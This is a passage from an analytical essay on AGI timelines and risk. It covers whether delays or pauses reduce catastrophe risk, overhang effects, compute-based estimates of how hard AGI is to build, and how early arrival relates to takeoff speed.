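yearly fall in risk > (1/40) × (1 − current risk) − 1/1,400.

The right-hand side is approximately the yearly chance of dying before the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch would have gone well. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 5% of its current value each year, the best time to launch is after almost nine years, when the risk is still about 32%. Many people would find it alarming to launch at that risk. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Someone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from a catastrophe and would generally wait longer.

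A 5% relative fall from 50% is 2.5 percentage points in the first year, two and a half times McAleese's rate. Bostrom assumes this figure to see what follows, so it is no better supported than McAleese's.

His more detailed model helps more here because it separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building AGI and deploying it. Before AGI, researchers study weaker systems and don't know the exact design they will need to make safe, so he assumes moderate progress. Once they have AGI, they can test it in confinement, adjust it, and use it to help with the safety work. He assumes a burst of very fast progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate, and very slow progress after that.

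If Bostrom is right, the effect of a year's delay depends on whether it comes before or after AGI is built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of research before AGI lowers the risk by one point and the first year with a finished AGI lowers it by ten. Building AGI a year later lowers the risk by only one point, because developers willing to pause would have had the year with the finished system anyway. Keeping the finished system out of use for a year lowers it by ten, without changing the arrival date. In some of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI sooner than planned and spend part of the time saved on a pause.

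The fast burst is plausible, but nobody has observed it, and it requires developers to stop. Bostrom thinks the length of a pause may be easier to choose than the date of AGI, which depends on how hard the problem is and on competitive investment. But he expects background dangers to get worse at just this point, because near-AGI systems could also help people make bioweapons or start wars. The tiny state risks in McAleese's comparison may therefore be a poor guide to a pause in the last year or two before AGI.

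### Late by what means

So far an unspecified accident has moved the date. But nobody can change the arrival date on its own, any more than a doctor can change a patient's weight on its own. Losing ten kilos through exercise, surgery or illness has different effects on health, and "the effect of losing ten kilos" has no single value. Similarly, let a and b be two actions that would each bring AGI to 2040. In general

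P(C | do(a)) ≠ P(C | do(b)),

even though T = 2040 after both. do(T = 2040) therefore has no definite value until somebody names the action.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several ways to slow AI. Funding could fall, people and money could move from dangerous projects to other work, researchers could agree to halt certain kinds of work until they are confident it is safe, and governments could limit chips. The table compares some ways AGI might arrive late.

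| Why AGI is late | What continues during the wait | What may pile up unused |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to build | Everything, including safety research on steadily stronger systems | Little, because developers use what they have |
| Investment falls | Cheaper research on algorithms, and slower progress on chips | Money that could come back quickly |
| Governments cap chips | Research on algorithms | Algorithms that would do much more with more chips |
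| Governments ban AI research, and it later resumes | Progress on chips, unless the ban covers it | Cheap computing power and untested ideas |

Difficulty affects both the date and the risk, so the first row isn't an action. The other three rows are closer to real choices, although investment might also fall because AI had disappointed people, in which case the fall would be evidence of difficulty.

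How safety research fares depends on what causes the delay. A fall in investment could cut funding for safety teams too, and the remaining researchers would have fewer strong models to study. Under a chip cap, safety researchers might see new algorithms working on a small scale for years. Under a complete research ban, they would have plenty of time to think about the models that existed when it began.

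A ban also affects who finishes first. In the fifteen-year ban that Kokotajlo apparently imagined in 2022, the developers who obey the rules stop, which leaves North Korea. McAleese similarly worries that as computing power gets cheaper, smaller groups can afford to build superintelligence but may have no money for a safety team. More groups make races worse and agreements harder, and inspectors could miss the small ones because they are less visible than large laboratories.

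### When a pause makes takeoff faster

In the North Korean example, the overhang is in hardware. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong* quotes an estimate by Nora Belrose, a critic of a pause, that the computing power a dollar buys will keep doubling every 2.5 years if a pause does not cover chip research. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much after ten years and 64 times as much after fifteen. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, accepts that this is a serious concern. The estimate may be too high for a long ban because it extends a trend from 2006 to 2021, and a ban would remove some of the demand that pays for better chips.

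*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* models how the unused advances could make takeoff faster. It treats capability as the sum of three quantities, each on a logarithmic scale: the money spent on training, the computation each dollar buys, and the capability developers get from each unit of computation (software efficiency). Explosive takeoff starts when capability reaches a fixed level, roughly when AI can automate over 90% of cognitive work.

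Each quantity has a limited stock of improvements left to find. Developers use up part of each stock before takeoff, and AI researchers then race through the rest. The maximum speed of takeoff is the sum, over the three stocks, of

initial size × share still unused × rate of use.

Takeoff begins at a fixed total, so if one quantity is held back, the others must have risen further by then. Suppose AGI is six factors of ten away, and developers would normally get three from computing and three from software. If software research pauses while computing power keeps growing, they might instead get five from computing and one from software. The AI researchers then have two extra factors of ten left to find in software, and they can find and apply them faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

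Higher training spending also speeds up AI research after the AI is finished. Under the model's assumptions, spending 100 times as much on training means using a supercomputer that can afterwards run ten times as many copies of the AI. These copies do AI research with diminishing returns, so ten times as many copies together make progress about 3.2 times as fast.

Tripling the use of the investment stock before takeoff raises the maximum speed from 24 to 52 factors of ten per year. Without the effect of extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. Most of the increase comes from the extra copies, which come from higher spending. The post simulates a rise in investment and argues that a pause in software research would have similar effects. The similarity depends on whether developers make up for the missing software by spending more or wait for better chips.

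The author chose several of the rates so that takeoff would begin around 2040, and describes the speeds as illustrative. The model leaves out the safety research humans would do during the wait, and the AI researchers may speed things up less than it assumes. With long timelines, spending would reach its ceiling before takeoff anyway, so investing earlier doesn't change the maximum speed.

One reply to the post disputes the assumption that the stock of possible investment is fixed. The commenter argues that this stock doubles every couple of years as companies produce more AI chips, so spending more now leaves less time for it to grow. The author agreed that this was worth correcting. Another commenter pointed out that technology only limits how fast takeoff could go, and that governments or developers could choose to go far more slowly if a pause gave them firm control. This second reply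 seems more fundamental, because it means that a pause could slow takeoff even while raising its maximum possible speed.

The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for a chip cap. If developers can't get more computing power, they have to get more of the six factors of ten from software, perhaps five, which leaves fewer software improvements to make when takeoff begins. They also have less hardware to run copies on. A cap that failed suddenly could still cause a jump, because developers could then run their more efficient algorithms on many new chips. Whether a pause causes overhang therefore depends on what it stops and how it ends.

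Past technologies provide little evidence about what extra time would do in AI. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where progress stopped for some outside reason, then jumped back to its old trend because the inputs had improved in the meantime. The search also covered technologies that governments banned and later allowed again. The closest match was the land speed record. These results suggest that a strong overhang is unusual, but they are weaker evidence about AI research done by AI, because a faster car can't design the next one.

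### Plans for a slower arrival

Recent proposals for slowing AI differ a lot in how much time they would gain. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts four plans by their political support. With strong international cooperation, Plan A allows ten years of safety work and a slow takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C relies only on a leading company that is willing to use up its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited computing power and little support from the rest of the company.

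A company that stops training for a few weeks is closest to Plan C. If the company is in the lead, its pause may delay the first AGI by a few weeks, unless a competitor overtakes it. If it is behind, the pause may not delay the first AGI at all, but it could still give staff time to fix a safety problem. Bostrom's pause before deployment could likewise lower the risk without changing the arrival date.

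Comparing the risk under these plans wouldn't isolate the effect of time either. The ten years in Plan A come with cooperating governments, generous spending and a controlled takeoff, all of which could reduce the risk even if the wait were shorter. A ten-year delay caused by a chip shortage would lack most of them.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, a much longer plan that Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since published. In this scenario, the United States and China make a verifiable deal to prevent runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within the next few years. People spend a decade cautiously solving alignment, spreading control of the technology widely and keeping their decisions reversible. AI development continues during that time, and the economy grows very fast.

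Under this deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2040, about when AGI would arrive after the fifteen-year ban that North Korea breaks. But with the deal, the countries with the strongest AI would still be working together and would have a decade of experience with advanced systems. After the ban, the first country to build AGI would be one that had ignored everyone else's rules, and the rest of the world might have spent those years studying the AI of 2025.

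## What an early date says about how hard AGI is to build

Learning that AGI had arrived in 2029 would be evidence that it was easy to build, because developers probably wouldn't have finished by then if it were hard. The strength of that evidence depends on how much computation AGI might need and how fast developers can supply it.

### A ceiling on the training requirement

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures how hard AGI is to build by its training requirement, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) needed to train it with the algorithms of 2020. The framework builds on an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra. Better algorithms reduce the computation developers need, while better chips and higher spending allow larger training runs. In the framework, AGI arrives when the largest run is big enough.

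It is easier to keep the requirement fixed and count better algorithms as extra computation. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP with algorithms 100 times as efficient as those of 2020 then counts as 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute. If AGI arrives by 2030, the requirement can't have been higher than the effective compute developers had by then.

Suppose that the largest run in 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the largest run grows fivefold each year. Suppose also that algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020 and will go on doing so. Effective compute in 2030 is then

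5 × 10²⁶ × 5⁵ × 3¹⁰ ≈ 9 × 10³⁴ FLOP,

or roughly 10³⁵. Davidson's median requirement in 2023 was 10³⁶ FLOP, for AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He was very unsure of it. To represent that, assume that the exponent follows a normal distribution with a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 3, so that it has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 33 and 39. The spread of 3 is an assumption for this example and isn't Davidson's.

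On these figures, AGI has a 37% chance of arriving by 2030. Someone who learns that it did can discard every requirement above the ceiling. The average exponent among those that remain is

μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ.

Here μ is 36, σ is 3 and c is the exponent of the 2030 ceiling, just under 35. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The average falls to 32.9 if AGI arrives by 2030, about three factors of ten below the original 36, and rises to 37.8 if it doesn't.

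The absence of AGI so far makes little difference here. The same growth gives an effective compute of about 2 × 10³⁰ in 2026, and only 3% of the distribution lies below that. Removing that 3% moves the average for early arrival from 32.9 to 33.2. A bigger omission is the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's framework can give this possibility some probability, but an early arrival by scaling alone would rule it out.

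### How fast do algorithms improve?

The threefold yearly gain is much less certain than the calculation suggests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They estimated how much capability extra computation adds by comparing models within three of Meta's LLaMA families, since models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms and data.

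Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. Two of the families gave about fourfold and fivefold, but LLaMA 3.1 gave twentyfold, and they couldn't explain why. Applying their rates to the whole decade from 2020 to 2030 goes beyond what they measured, but shows how sensitive the calculation is to the rate.

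| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute in 2030 (FLOP) | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Average exponent if AGI arrives by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no gain) | 2 × 10³⁰ | 3% | 29.1 |
| 3× | 9 × 10³⁴ | 37% | 32.9 |
| 6× | 9 × 10³⁷ | 74% | 34.7 |
| 50× | 2 × 10⁴⁷ | over 99.9% | 36.0 |

The slower the progress, the more surprising an early AGI would be and the easier it must have been to build. The last row can't be right as it stands. With a fiftyfold yearly gain, effective compute would have reached about 4 × 10³⁷ in 2026, and there would already have been a 70% chance of AGI. Anyone who believes progress has been that fast since 2020 must think AGI is harder to build than Davidson's median implies.

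If the growth rate is uncertain, early arrival suggests both that AGI was easier to build than expected and that progress was faster. For example, if the yearly gain could easily be twofold or fivefold instead of threefold, the 2030 ceiling has a standard deviation of about two orders of magnitude. Given early arrival, the average requirement is then 2.5 orders of magnitude lower and the average ceiling 1.1 higher.

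AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but that computing power and algorithms have both advanced faster than he expected. With newer data, the model's median forecasts fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Much of the evidence that AGI may come early therefore concerns the speed of progress, and doesn't require a lower estimate of how hard AGI is to build.

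#### What the calculation leaves out

Asked about his model, Davidson said that it left out the cost of data, which he thought was a significant limitation. The model included energy and chip costs only through the trend in how much computation a dollar buys.

Effective compute is also a simplification. It assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, as Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to the scale of real models is risky, but some apparent progress in algorithms may come from using the same few ideas in larger runs. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the rest. His best guess for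 the total yearly gain is tenfold, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

AGI may also need abilities that benchmarks hardly measure. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI system based on Anthropic's Claude. The system managed daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term planning, and the shop's bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many human shopkeepers fail too, so this is weak evidence. If AGI arrived by 2029, it would mean that developers had found a quick way to supply the missing abilities, or that AGI hadn't needed them.

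### If growth slows around 2030

Fivefold yearly growth in the computing power used for the largest training run will be hard to sustain until 2030. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If both trends continued from 2025 to 2030, the largest run would need 32 times its 2025 share of new chips, unless it lasted longer.

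Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but Wiblin expects AI companies to be using a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030, after which they can't keep diverting production from phones, computers and games.

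Money could also become a constraint. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will expand in smaller steps when costs reach hundreds of billions of dollars and returns are uncertain. Larger projects also take longer to complete. The returns look less uncertain now. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026 and that it sells AI for well above the cost of running it. But he also says the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year, which more revenue can't quickly change.

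Training data may run short as well. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP might need 400 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion, including low-quality text. Developers can repeat the same text a few times with little loss, so this limit is less strict than the one on chips.

Growth in computing power therefore seems likely to slow somewhat by about 2030. If the largest training run grows only 2.5-fold a year from 2025, while algorithms still improve threefold a year, the chance of AGI by 2030 in the example drops from 37% to 20%. The average exponent given early arrival also drops, from 32.9 to 31.8, so an early AGI would have to be even easier to build.

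#### Scaling or new ideas

A slowdown would also affect what we could infer from a later date. Before the slowdown, computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms bring a threefold gain, so computation supplies 59% of the growth in effective compute, measured in factors of ten. If growth in computation then falls to 1.5-fold a year and algorithms keep their pace, computation's share falls to 27%. AGI in 2029 would therefore come mainly from larger training runs, while AGI in 2038 would owe more to new ideas.

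This distinction has two weaknesses. First, new ideas have contributed to recent progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An early AGI built from such models would result partly from that idea as well as from scale.

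The other weakness is that researchers need computing power to find and test better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experiments are the only limit on algorithmic progress. In its model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of computing for experiments. Halving the growth rate of computing therefore eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency too, and of anything that depends on the two together.

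They apply this to the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they expect AI to manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. Time horizons have recently grown faster than the long-run trend behind those dates, so the dates may be too late, but the slowdown would still matter.

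If Whitfill and colleagues are right, the slowdown to 1.5-fold growth would cut the yearly gain from algorithms from threefold to about 1.3-fold. Effective compute would then take more than three years to grow tenfold, up from about ten months. AGI in 2038 might mean that the requirement was only slightly above the 2030 ceiling, or that somebody found an idea that needed few experiments. Their model leaves out the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress enough to overcome the shortage of computing power, so it probably overstates the delay if that happens.

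### How soon others could build it

If AGI were easy to build, it would be dangerous partly because other developers could soon build it too. The first developer's caution would give little protection against later developers who were careless.

Suppose a company has one hundredth of the computing power used to train the first AGI and never gets any more. It can't train its own AGI until better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, this takes 4.2 years. But copying an existing capability may be much easier than reaching it first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an existing AI falls 16- to 60-fold each year. At that rate, the wait is 13 to 20 months. The estimate comes from lines drawn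 through the most efficient models released from 2023 to 2025. Ho warns that such lines often rest on a handful of models and can give absurdly high rates.

The lag also depends on whether the first developer can keep its methods secret. Ho worries that other laboratories could quickly copy an important advance if it were easy to replicate. Later, novices might be able to train models good enough to help them make biological weapons.

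Running a copied AGI would get cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen about five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a system that costs $1 million to run would cost $10,000 two to three years later. Part of the decline came from competition between companies, which might not continue.

AGI could be especially hard to regulate if it is easy to build. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, so that officials can concentrate on a few large developers. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. If AGI needs less computation than expected, smaller projects could build dangerous systems before governments have any reason to watch them closely.

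In any given year, AGI that requires 10³³ is a thousand times cheaper to train than AGI that requires 10³⁶. With the growth assumed earlier, a run one fiftieth the size of the largest would be enough for the easier AGI in 2030, while even the largest would be too small for the harder one. But chips get cheaper over time, which is why McAleese worried about small groups building superintelligence after a long delay. An early date suggests that AGI is easier to build, but it also gives small groups less time to benefit from cheaper chips. An early date is therefore evidence of rapid spread only if the lower requirement reduces the cost of training more than waiting for cheaper chips would.

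### Why surprise matters

How much we learn from an early date depends on how strongly we expected it. The table keeps the same spread of three factors of ten but varies the chance a forecaster gave to AGI by 2030. It shows how far the average exponent moves once the forecaster learns that AGI has arrived by then.

| Chance given to AGI by 2030 | Change if it arrives by then | Change if it doesn't |
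|---|---|---|
| 1% | −8.0 | +0.1 |
| 10% | −5.3 | +0.6 |
| 50% | −2.4 | +2.4 |
| 90% | −0.6 | +5.3 |

The two changes always cancel when weighted by their probabilities. At 10%, for example, a one-in-ten chance of a large fall balances a nine-in-ten chance of a small rise. Forecasters at 10% and 90% have the same gap of 5.9 between their early and late averages. But the forecaster at 10% changes their estimate much more after an early arrival than after a late one, and the reverse is true at 90%.

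Current forecasts differ enough for this to matter. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, in 2047. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) similarly gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work.

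The AI Futures Project, which includes Lifland and Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. In December 2025, Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace a leading AI developer's entire coding staff was mid-2032. Kokotajlo's median was around 2029, and he gave only a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

Different definitions explain part of this disagreement. An AI that can replace programmers might still be far from AGI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But they are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, since Kokotajlo's 6% refers to AGI itself.

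AGI in 2029 would surprise the panel's median expert, who would look for an explanation, such as AGI needing much less training than expected. Kokotajlo would need little explanation for 2029 but a good deal for the 2050s, such as AGI requiring an ability that today's methods can't supply, or a long ban like the one he apparently imagined in 2022. If a poll asked both to estimate the risk given AGI in the 2050s, they would have different worlds in mind.

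The same person's answer can also change for this reason. When Lifland gave a 60% risk for AGI in 2025–2029, he gave AGI only an 8% chance of arriving then. By December 2025 he gave a 10% chance that AI could replace a developer's whole coding staff by mid-2027, and a better than even chance that it could within another five years. AGI in 2029 would now surprise him less, so he would learn less from it about how hard AGI was to build. If he repeated his poll today, the risk he gave for an early date might be closer to his overall estimate, even if he still thought extra time would help just as much.

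## Why early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together, and when they do not

If AGI turns out to be easy to build, takeoff will probably be fast as well. Christiano measured takeoff by AI's effect on the world. Davidson measures it as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and when it could readily automate all of them. A task counts as readily automatable if automating it would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Employers might take far longer to automate it, so Davidson's definition measures AI's abilities, not its effect on the economy. Takeoff in this sense essentially ends when AGI arrives.

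### Two relations with opposite signs

Davidson's 2023 odds assume that AGI arrives by 2100 and depend a good deal on the training requirement. He warned that further arguments could easily change them.

| Median training requirement | Takeoff under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP (his own estimate) | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The length of takeoff depends mainly on how much more effective compute AI needs to do 100% of tasks than to do 20%. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much. Astral Codex Ten explains that this gap can't be wider than the one between existing AI and AGI. If AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, the largest models of 2022, which used about 10²⁴, were twelve factors of ten short. Davidson subtracted three because those models seemed far from doing 20% of the work, which left a gap of at most nine factors of ten.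 With a requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, the same calculation leaves at most four.

Within those limits, there is little evidence about the gap. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times as large takes roughly ten times as much computation to train, so a tenfold gap might be enough. But machines can do some jobs by means that don't generalise. Davidson estimates that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, mostly farm work, without getting close to automating the rest. He found a wide gap most plausible if AGI is very hard to build. Progress might also be slower then, because developers would already be using a large share of the world's chips and hardware might be near its limits.

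Now keep the difficulty of AGI fixed at 10³⁶ FLOP and vary only the gap. If the gap is 10,000-fold, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP. If it is 100-fold, AI can't do them until 10³⁴. The wider gap makes takeoff slower, but it also means that useful AI appears sooner, attracts investment and does some of the research, which brings AGI forward. In Davidson's model, making takeoff two years shorter at fixed difficulty delays AGI by three years. Since

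arrival of AGI = arrival of 20% automation + length of takeoff,

the AI that can do 20% of tasks must then arrive five years later. The table shows four equally likely worlds that follow this ratio. The dates are invented.

| Difficulty of AGI | AI can do 20% of tasks | Length of takeoff | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2026 | 3 years | 2029 |
| Easy | 2031 | 1 year | 2032 |
| Hard | 2039 | 6 years | 2045 |
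| Hard | 2044 | 4 years | 2048 |

At each level of difficulty, takeoff is slower when AGI arrives earlier. Across all four worlds, however, earlier arrival tends to go with faster takeoff. Takeoff averages two years in the easy worlds and five in the hard ones, and the correlation between arrival date and length of takeoff is +0.72. A forecaster would have to be about 97% sure which level of difficulty was right for this correlation to turn negative.

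People should therefore draw different conclusions from an early date depending on what they already know. Someone who has little idea how hard AGI is to build should expect a faster takeoff on learning that it arrived in 2029, while someone who was already confident about the difficulty should infer that AI became useful early and that takeoff was slow.

In the earlier example, the average training requirement was about five orders of magnitude lower if AGI arrived by 2030 than if it didn't. The two rows of Davidson's odds differ by the same amount, and the chance of a takeoff under a year is 15 percentage points higher in the row with the lower requirement. If such a takeoff raises the risk by 20 points more than a slower one, the extra 15 points of probability add 3 points to the risk, a small part of the 28-point drop in the median vote in Lifland's poll. Takeoff speed could explain much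 more of that drop only if it were linked to the date by more than the training requirement, or made a much larger difference to the risk.

### What newer simulations show

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff between later points, from an automated coder (an AI that could replace a leading developer's whole coding staff) to superintelligence. In the December 2025 version of its model, the fastest takeoffs usually depend on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. As AI gets better at this, it speeds up research, which further improves its taste.

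Let b be the time each doubling of the research speed-up takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took, when only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months and b is 0.7, ten doublings take 19 months. If b is 1.2, they take 13 years. (The six months is invented, and more computing power would shorten both.)

With Lifland's settings, the central value of b is 1.2. In 38% of simulations b is below 1, so doublings speed up, and in 17% it is below 0.7, which makes the feedback very fast. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder (a system slightly stronger than the automated coder) arrives in 2027, the share below 0.7 rises to 35%. Very fast feedback is therefore about twice as common in the early simulations, but nearly two thirds of them still lack it.

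Part of the correlation arises because some settings make automation more useful both before and after coding is fully automated. The rest comes from the modellers' assumption that coding ability and research taste tend to improve quickly together, so the 35% figure is only partly independent evidence that early dates and fast takeoffs go together.

Their forecasts of dates and takeoff have since moved separately. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median dates for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, after AI's time horizon on coding tasks grew faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo's predicted takeoff became only slightly faster. In a later revision, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again, but very fast takeoffs became less likely in its forecast because it added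 the time developers need to retrain a model before it can benefit from better algorithms.

The dates also depend on how one reads the time-horizon data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR, which measures AI abilities, thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle that parameter. Some of the spread in simulated dates may therefore reflect doubts about the measure and have little to do with takeoff speed. The AI Futures Project has since also estimated the date from coding speed-ups and from company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates.

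Lifland's own forecast gives a slow takeoff substantial probability. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with about a one in five chance that it takes more than ten years.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought gives a different reason to expect early takeoffs to be fast. AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software improvements take effect fastest because they can run on existing chips. New chip designs have to be manufactured, and expanding production takes longer still because it requires new factories. Forethought expects AI to automate the faster kinds of improvement first, so an early takeoff would be driven mostly by software, while a late one would be more likely to depend on chip production.

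Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together mainly because a late date is evidence about what takeoff requires. If improving software were enough to start a rapid takeoff, it would probably have done so soon after AI learned to do software research. A takeoff that begins in the 2040s therefore suggests that software alone wasn't enough. But if an accident delayed AI research by ten years, the feedback loop of AI improving its own software would be just as strong when research resumed.

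Ajeya Cotra similarly writes, in a footnote to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, that slower takeoff probably goes with a longer wait for AI that can fully automate science. In the slow takeoff she describes, AI can't improve itself explosively until machines have also taken over the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs. People would see factories changing before they saw a fully automated scientist. The world would still become unrecognisable within a few years of that point.

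Late takeoffs are also likely to be slower because growth in computing power will probably slow. In simulations where software improvements peter out, AI needs more computing power to reach superintelligence, and that extra computing power might be slow to come if the automated coder arrived in 2038.

### When late takeoffs might be faster

Kokotajlo isn't sure that the correlation in his own model is right. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, he wrote that part of him expects takeoff to be extremely fast if AGI comes late, because a vast amount of computing power would have built up by then. Computing power may grow more slowly in the 2030s, but the stock of chips would be much larger. The first methods to succeed might also use that computing power very inefficiently, which would leave a lot for AI researchers to improve.

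A calculation quoted by Astral Codex Ten shows why the stock matters. Suppose developers train AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months, and running one copy takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A tenth of the training chips could then run 100 million copies. If doubling software efficiency takes 4 million researcher-years by that time, the copies could do it in about a month.

Suppose instead that AGI had needed only 10²⁸ FLOP to train. Training compute rises roughly with the square of a model's size, so the model might be a hundred times smaller and need a hundredth of the compute to run. A tenth of the training chips would then run one million copies, a hundredth as many as before. These AI researchers would have more easy discoveries left to make, which could make up for their smaller number. Easier AGI therefore doesn't guarantee a faster takeoff once AIs take over the research, and Davidson's result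 covers only the period before AGI.

The link would be weaker still if AGI depended on a single discovery. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have long thought that somebody might find a new kind of AI that works much better than today's. That could happen in 2029 or in 2049, when there would be far more chips to run it on. In 2023 Davidson estimated about a 6% chance of a jump near human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

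Even if early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together, people who expect the first need not expect the second. Planned Obsolescence describes many sceptics of AI risk who expect AGI within a few years but think it will take a very long time to change the physical world. Cotra suspects that most of the remaining disagreement about risk comes from this. She also notes that people who expect AGI in a year or two often use a weak definition of it, so they have to predict a longer takeoff from AGI to superintelligence, even if they agree with everyone else about what will happen each year.

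### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In a slow takeoff, AI should speed up research well before AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project collected several estimates of how much it already does.

| Estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| A METR study | Coding | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| Greenblatt's private estimate | All labour in AI research | 1.7 times |
| Kokotajlo's median | Coding at AI companies | 2 times |
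| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | Coding | 4 times |

METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate AI's effect. A survey seven months before the 4-fold figure gave 1.25, but the two aren't quite comparable, because the 1.25 was the median among the company's heaviest users of its coding tool and the later figure is an average.

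Epoch AI instead used language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each change that 41 core contributors made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates of the time saved as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

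None of these figures shows that AI research as a whole has doubled its pace. Coding is only part of the work, and researchers still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Benchmark scores have risen faster since 2024, but Kokotajlo thought in December 2025 that the more likely cause was a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which companies can't keep up for long. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI was making software progress 50% faster by early 2026. When the AI Futures Project checked the scenario against events, overall progress was running at 70–90% of the predicted pace, but the speed-up of research was much further behind. Part of that shortfall comes from a lower estimate of the initial speed-up.

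Small differences in these estimates change the projected dates substantially. Kokotajlo assumes that the gain from AI, the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months, and that programmers will be about 20 times as fast when AI can replace them. Reaching that speed-up takes 21 months from his 2-fold estimate and 33 months from an estimate of 1.2-fold. A reader objected that even a programmer who works 20 times as fast may still be indispensable, so a speed-up is weak evidence that AI could do the job alone.

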